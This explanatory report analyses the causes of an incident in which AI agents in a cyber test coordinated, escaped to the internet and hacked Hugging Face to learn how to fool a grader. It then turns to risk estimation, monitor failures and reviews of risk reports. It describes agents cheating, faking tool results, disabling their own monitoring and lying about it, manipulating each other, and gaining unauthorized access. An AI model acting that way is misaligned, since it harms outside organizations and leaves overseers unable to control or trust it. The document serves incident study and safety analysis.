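The agents did not know that the grader did not check how they got the flag. Within hours of the main board's first message, they had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But the instructions said that other methods would fail, and some agents had read the public ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would check their method. They attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how to fool this nonexistent check. If the instructions had described the real grading, many agents would probably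 have submitted their flags and stopped. This might have prevented the intrusion, but the agents would still have cheated.

### Training and communication

OpenAI used AI monitors to search the written reasoning from past training runs. In one run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they were not supposed to touch. Unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI also found episodes in which a model cheated and received a reward.

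Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more likely, so the mechanism is clear, but the size of its effect is uncertain. A model may probe more as it becomes more capable, even if nobody rewards probing. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train a copy without rewarding those episodes and give it the same test. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed".

Of 533 agents that were active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. This figure has no comparison group, because Wijk and colleagues analyzed only agents that had used the board, out of at least tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Tracing messages gives better evidence that communication contributed to the attack. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them, and others then used them. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group achieved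 things a single agent probably could not have, but they add that more experiments are needed to know how hard some of those steps were.

The rebuild of the package service on July 6 was an unplanned experiment. Staff closed the known hole, withdrew a shared password and started with an empty message board. Agents reached the internet again soon after midnight on July 8, about three hours after the earliest run in Wijk and colleagues' data began. The old hole was therefore not necessary for the failure. The rebuild had left in place a shared service with internet access and agents inclined to probe it.

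On July 8 some agents set up a message board, and about five hours later another agent, unaware of the first board, started the one that became the main channel. Preventing the first message on either board would probably have changed little, because agents could have used the other one. Agents had also built a board and reached the internet in May and June, so July differed mainly in how far they got, although OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" with a rare combination of causes.

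### Would the safeguards and warnings have stopped it?

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. With ChatGPT's production software and its standing instructions, the rate "can drop over 100x". This is the only controlled comparison of a safeguard in either account. It changes the software and the instructions together, so it doesn't show which one helped. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not name the model it tested.

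Two other claims come from running safeguards over old transcripts. OpenAI found that a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The other claim is that OpenAI's current monitor of agents' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so catching the same incident may be an easy test. An alert also does not stop a run. On June 27, people received an alert, traced the activity to its source, and then let the test continue. The monitor would have prevented the break-in only if staff had also decided differently.

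OpenAI says that weak escalation of early warnings contributed to the incident. The three warnings probably differed in value:

- **Late May.** Acting then could have helped by two routes, by securing the package service and by changing the training of the research model, part of which took place while agents had the board and internet access.
- **June 27.** Stopping the run might have avoided the crash on July 4, but staff could have restarted the tests with the same weaknesses.
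- **July 5.** Staff did act, and their repair failed within days.

The earliest warning was therefore probably the most useful one, but no experiment supports that ranking.

### Reading motives from transcripts

The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI says they were trying to cheat "by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's shorter article also gives the grader an important role.

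Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the grader, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' past runs, and 21 as wishing to help other agents. It classified the grader as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or past runs as the main motive for about 30. The motive affects which repairs would work, because keeping solutions off the internet would do little about agents trying to fool a grader.

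The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack. They warn that its reviews often reflected the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, its review failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

A stated reason may also not be the real one. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. OpenAI treats this as one agent manipulating another. The order of events fits that explanation, but the first agent might have gone ahead without the message. Many reruns from just before the message, with and without it, could have tested this.

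### What the missing records leave undecided

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover a little over 90% of agents' activity on the main board from July 7 to July 13. To check, they picked 100 messages at random. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six only to an agent.

On their second visit, they had only about 285 transcripts, covering roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion. They did not learn that agents had successfully faked the results of some of their own tool calls until the third visit, when they had the larger set.

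| Gap | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|
| At least 96 transcripts contain faked tool results, apparently small tests | Whether a logged command always ran as recorded |
| OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights | Whether agents altered messages, which the investigators think unlikely |
| Many agents stopped at once around 01:30 on July 12, including all 11 main coordinators, and the investigators don't know why | Whether the attack would have faded without Hugging Face's response on July 13 |
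| The investigators saw one transcript from before the July 6 rebuild | How the first board developed, except by OpenAI's account |
| Training, safeguards and OpenAI's response were outside their remit | Whether outsiders would agree with OpenAI about those causes |

OpenAI set the investigation's dates as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the evidence came from July 7 onward. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the narrower range, starting July 7. With either range, the claims about training in May and the first missed warning depend on OpenAI's own account.

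OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the outside account, and it removed some details of how the research model was trained. The investigators say that, apart from cuts they point out, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objects that a report written on these terms cannot count as independent. The investigators acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings. The objection gives more reason to worry about what the account leaves out than to doubt findings that embarrass OpenAI.

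### What investigators need developers to keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into three types, and this incident has all three. System-related factors include training, which here rewarded some cheating. Contextual factors include malicious instructions planted in what an agent reads, and the messages from other agents worked in a similar way here. Cognitive factors include misunderstandings, such as the agents' false belief about the grader.

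Ezell and colleagues say that to find out which factors mattered, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. They recommend that developers keep this information and provide it on request. OpenAI best met the need for logs, supplying full transcripts that included the agents' reasoning but not the times of individual actions. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate the times from moments when an agent happened to see the time. Where such moments were frequent, the median error was about 12 seconds, but their worst test estimate was off by about nine hours, which is enough to reverse the order of a cause and its effect.

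The investigators also had fairly good information about tools. They received about 1.2 million entries from the main board, but they could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to request each dataset.

Access to the system was the weakest part of the investigation. OpenAI encrypted the research model after the incident and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution for a model that had just attacked another company, but it also prevented the reruns that could settle questions about motive. Keeping a copy in a fully isolated environment might have allowed both containment and reruns, though restored runs do not always match the originals.

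*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) counts organizational factors among the causes that an incident analysis should identify. Identifying them here would require records of why on-call staff let the June 27 run continue, what the people who approved the July restart knew, and who decided to run these tests without monitors. OpenAI discloses several of these decisions but says little about the reasons for them, and it is still reviewing its processes. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticizes OpenAI's report for its lack of reflection on decision-making and safety culture. METR wants companies to log such incidents and commission deeper investigations of the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Those investigations would focus on the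 agents' "motives", so they could also leave the reasons for a company's decisions unexplained.

### Models, tests or management

Several critics attribute the incident to management. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". In her view, talk of the models' intent lets OpenAI escape responsibility. *AI Governance* (Cahoon and Sparacino, 2026) summarizes a similar argument by David Hoffman, a professor who calls the incident a governance failure and wants outside oversight of such tests. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) warns that stories about rogue AI steer regulators toward the wrong fixes.

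Hoffman's and Klonick's arguments were public by late July, before either detailed account appeared. The later disclosure that staff had traced the agents' activity on June 27 and let the test continue strengthens the case for a management failure.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of variables. Wijk and colleagues studied agents that had all taken the same test with the same safeguards off. These shared conditions cannot explain why one agent joined the attack and another refused, so they become part of the background, like the shape of the track in the simulated driving study. If an engineer instead compared the same model in a secure sandbox and an insecure one, the model would be the background and the sandbox would explain the difference. STPA would include both the model and the sandbox, because it treats managers as controllers too.

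A very simple causal model of the incident might be:

intrusion = (agents inclined to break out) AND (a route to the internet) AND (nobody stops them)

Each condition is a necessary explanation, and the three together are a sufficient one. This model is consistent with both Khlaaf's claim that better engineering would have prevented the incident and OpenAI's claim that its models' behavior helped cause it.

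Cutting the route to the internet is the most reliable fix for this test, because it works whatever the agents are inclined to do. But isolating the ExploitGym sandboxes would not have prevented what happened on May 26, when agents in an unrelated workload that was allowed some internet access used leaked Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the site. An explanation must include the models' behavior to cover this case, and it must also include management to show why staff failed to stop such behavior for seven weeks.

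A claim about a model's inclinations can simply mean that the model breaks out more often than another would under the same conditions, with no implication of intent. The research model's 95% share of the attacking agents is not enough to show this, because neither account includes the number of agents OpenAI launched on each model.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

OpenAI's repairs after July rely heavily on monitoring. In October 2026 it described two new cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation.

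Reruns could narrow down the possible causes. If the instructions were too vague, adding "leave the monitoring on" should end the behavior. If the agents were removing anything that slowed their work, they should be as likely to switch off a harmless program that got in the way as a monitor. If they switched off monitors more often, over-persistence would not be enough to explain it. The false denial needs a separate test, because an agent could weaken a monitor for one reason and lie about it for another.

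The October cases also add an arrow to the causal graph, from the agents to the monitor. In July, people had left the monitors off, so an analyst could treat monitoring as a condition that the agents did not affect. OpenAI's estimate that its current monitor would have raised the alarm a day before the Hugging Face break-in assumes that the agents would have left it running.

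## Estimating risk when failures are rare and records incomplete

An investigation can show how agents broke out of one test without showing how often the same thing would happen in the next thousand tests. To estimate that frequency, engineers need a probability for each step of the failure pathway, and for AI systems many of those probabilities are unknown.

### From a pathway to a rate

Nuclear engineers combine fault trees, which work backwards from a failure, with *event trees*, which start from an initiating event and follow what could happen next. Along the way are *barriers*, meaning anything that should stop the event from becoming a failure, such as a checking program or a human approval. For an initiating event $A$ and two barriers,

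$$P(\text{failure}) = P(A) \times P(\text{barrier 1 fails} \mid A) \times P(\text{barrier 2 fails} \mid A,\ \text{barrier 1 failed}).$$

The supply-ordering agent used earlier to explain pathway scores fits this pattern. The wrong price is the initiating event, and the checking program and the manager are the barriers. If 1 order in 100 million goes out wrong, a company that places 10 million orders a year should expect one such failure every ten years.

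Each factor needs its own data. Records of normal use show how often wrong prices appear, and planted errors show how often the checker misses them. The manager's miss rate is harder to measure because it covers only errors that the checker missed, which may be the least obvious ones. Testing the manager with easy errors would make that rate look too low.

Errors in the factors also multiply. If each of the three could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27. If the errors are independent and partly cancel, the combined error is closer to a factor of 7, which still leaves a range from about 1 in 15 million to 1 in 670 million.

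*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., February 2026) reports that information is missing at almost every step for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers disclose little about where and how people use their models, so outsiders can't count how often a pathway has a chance to start. Many safeguards are so new that nobody knows how often they fail in practice.

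Some researchers build quantitative risk models despite the missing data. In one method that Ziosi and colleagues describe, analysts choose representative scenarios, break each into steps, and estimate how the steps would go without AI. They then use benchmark scores to estimate how much AI changes each step, and combine the results. Researchers have built nine models of cybersecurity risk this way. The weakest part of the method is probably converting benchmark scores into real-world probabilities. Scores can change with small differences in prompting, and a test may understate what an AI model could do with better tools or more attempts.

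### What a clean test record shows

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%.$$

If an agent passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. At any higher rate, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After $n$ runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. An agent that handles 100,000 tasks a day could therefore fail 100 times a day and still have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

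Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. Ziosi and colleagues report that US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Engineers can instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the aircraft's parts, but AI developers have few comparable figures for the parts of their systems.

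The 0.1% limit is also valid only if the runs are independent. If the 3,000 runs are 30 attempts at each of 100 tasks, and each task either always fails or never fails, the repeats add no information. The limit is then about 3%, the same as for 100 runs.

The limit also holds only for conditions like those in the tests. If 2% of real tasks include something absent from the tests, such as a scanned document, all of those tasks could fail, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 2.1%. A model may also recognize when it is being tested, and one that behaved well only then could pass any number of tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

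An observed failure rate is also not enough to estimate risk under other conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. This is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. But the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. An analyst calculating the risk of a failure pathway could use the 21% as one factor, the rate at which this model oversteps in such a test, but would still need to know how often those conditions arise elsewhere.

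### Barriers that fail together

Suppose two barriers each fail 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from one shared cause that disables both. That cause occurs 0.1% of the time, and each barrier fails separately another 0.9% of the time, so the chance that both fail is about

$$0.001 + 0.009^2 = 0.001081,$$

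or 1 in 925. The shared cause makes the joint failure almost 11 times as likely, although each barrier on its own is as reliable as before. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*.

| Barriers, each failing 1% of the time | All independent | A tenth of failures from one shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a third barrier of the same kind hardly helps, because the shared cause disables it too. A third barrier that also fails 1% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the chance of all three failing together to about 1 in 92,500.

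Ordinary testing is bad at revealing a shared cause. In 1,000 trials with planted faults, the engineer should expect 0.1 joint failures if the barriers are independent and 1.1 if they are not, a difference too small to detect reliably with a single set of trials. The engineer can learn more by giving the second barrier 100 faults that the first one missed. An independent barrier would miss about one of them, while the barrier in this example would miss about 11. This method works for shared blind spots, but it would not reveal an outage that briefly disables both barriers unless the engineer recreates the outage.

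Failures in AI systems can have many shared causes. An agent and its monitor may run on the same language model and so misjudge the same things. A company may also switch off several safeguards for one purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four occurred in cybersecurity tests that one partner had built. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The usual cyber safeguards were off, as is standard in such tests. Isolation therefore mattered most in the tests where it failed, as in OpenAI's July incident. Counting the four cases as independent would overstate how much they show about other test environments, since they share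 a builder and a kind of fault.

A barrier can also stop working without anyone noticing. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had disclosed a gap in its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content) that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. How long a gap lasts matters as much as how often one opens. If a gap opens once in ten years and lasts eleven months, the affected traffic is unprotected about 9% of the time. If someone finds the gap within a day, this falls to 0.03%. Testing the classifier's accuracy while it is running would not reveal this difference.

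### What incident databases can support

When engineers have no failure rates of their own, they may turn to public collections of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database relies on voluntary reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor that builds its entries from news articles. The number of entries in any such collection is roughly

$$\text{entries} = \text{uses} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{share of failures that get an entry}.$$

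An incident database gives only the number of recorded incidents. If entries double in a year, the systems may have become less reliable, people may be using them twice as much, or journalists may have become more interested in failures. The failure rate could have halved while use quadrupled. Ziosi and colleagues warn that voluntary databases may contain the events that attract the most attention, which need not be the most likely or the most severe.

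Individual entries can also lack detail. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* covers a company's decision to dissolve a team. The monitor classes it as a "hazard" because no harm had occurred, so a total that includes hazards is not a count of failures. An AI system wrote both the summary and the reason for the classification. That reason mentions possible harm to health, security and communities, but the entry's labels for type of harm are "Reputational" and "Economic/Property". A researcher who sorted entries by these labels would miss the harm that led the monitor to include this one. The summary mentions the Hugging Face intrusion only briefly and doesn't explain how the agents got in.

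A database that records only failures can't show how much a suspected cause raises the failure rate. It can still show that a kind of failure has happened at least once, which is enough to add a pathway to a hazard analysis or write a new test.

A developer's own logs also include the runs that went well, but someone has to find the failures. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

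The scan found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but a scan that detects only 47% of incidents would also find all four about 5% of the time, since $0.47^4 \approx 0.05$. The known incidents also resembled one another, so the scan may be worse at finding other kinds. Planting varied, invented incidents in the logs would give a better estimate of what it misses. Dividing four by 481 million would give a tiny and nearly meaningless rate, because the first stage set aside 98% of the transcripts.

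### Failures that nobody has recorded or imagined

Suppose analysts identify five ways for a system to fail and estimate their combined probability at 1 in 10,000. A sixth pathway that nobody thought of could be more likely than all five together. It has no number because an estimate needs either past cases or a description of the steps, and here there is neither. Leaving it out of the sum amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Investigators have four main ways to respond:

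| Response | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound from tests of the whole system | Covers unimagined pathways that the tests can trigger | Too loose for rare failures |
| Structured expert judgment | Numbers for known steps without data | Experts can't rate a step they haven't thought of |
| Deliberate search for failures | Turns unknown pathways into known ones | Gives no failure rate |
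| Safety margin | Leaves room for errors of any kind | Nobody knows how large it should be |

Unlike pathway models, tests of the whole system can account for causes of failure that nobody has thought of. The 0.1% limit from 3,000 clean runs applies to all causes together, as long as real use resembles the tests.

In structured expert judgment, specialists estimate a range for each step separately. They may also answer questions with known answers, so the analyst can see whose ranges tend to be too narrow. Ziosi and colleagues think such methods may be necessary for rare and severe risks, but say researchers have hardly studied the methods' limits for frontier AI.

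An informal survey is much weaker evidence. METR (2026) criticized one that Anthropic had used in its February risk report to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The survey asked about people's use of the model. METR objected to its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, which matters in a small survey. If 19 of 20 people say no and one doesn't reply, the share who would say yes could be either 0% or 5%.

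Two independent searches for flaws can give a rough estimate of how many remain to be found. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 15 are probably about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. The teams have found 25 different flaws, so about five remain. This estimate is probably too low, because flaws that are hard for one team to find tend to be hard for the other as well. It also doesn't measure how often any of the flaws would cause a failure.

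The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin to allow for models that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities, and safeguards that someone bypasses or switches off. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers often leave such margins out. They usually define their limits by what a model can do rather than by the probability and severity of harm, so it is unclear what a tenfold margin would multiply. Where there is a probability, a tenfold margin may not be enough, since assuming independence in the example of the two barriers made the estimate wrong by a factor of almost 11.

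### METR's review of a risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 report applies this kind of reasoning to the risk of *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its argument has eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from some other kinds of misalignment. The company rated the overall risk as "low", up from "very low" in February.

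The report expresses its claims in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", which readers might interpret quite differently and which are hard to combine. Four lines of evidence support the claim about unnoticed misalignment, including experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. If they are independent, they can make a strong case together even though each is only moderately good. But models that recognize tests could have misled the company both in the past and now, so some of these lines of evidence may fail for the same reason.

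In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. The capability factor in the pathway was small enough to keep the product of all the factors small, even though the others were uncertain. An estimate that relies on limited capability becomes outdated as models improve, while evidence of reliable safeguards might have carried over to the next model.

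The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If the methods would often miss it, a verdict of "low" is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a method gives that verdict 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance of high risk should still think the chance is about 17% after a verdict of "low".

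Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal report, which included examples the company had withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who estimated from the public report how often the monitoring fails would therefore probably have got too low a figure, and would have had no way to tell.

The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. It relied only on the internal report, so they could not check what Anthropic's staff had chosen to put in it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

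METR had more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research.

In its earlier review of the February report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. The tests are better evidence, because the lack of reports counts only to the extent that someone would have noticed such automation and said so publicly, a weakness it shares with incident databases.

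Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that auditing such claims is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI and companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. For monitoring, this could include how many planted attacks each monitor missed and how many of those the others also missed. A company may have good reason to keep the attacks themselves secret, since they would show an attacker what gets through. Publishing the counts would reveal much less and would let outsiders calculate how often the monitors fail together.
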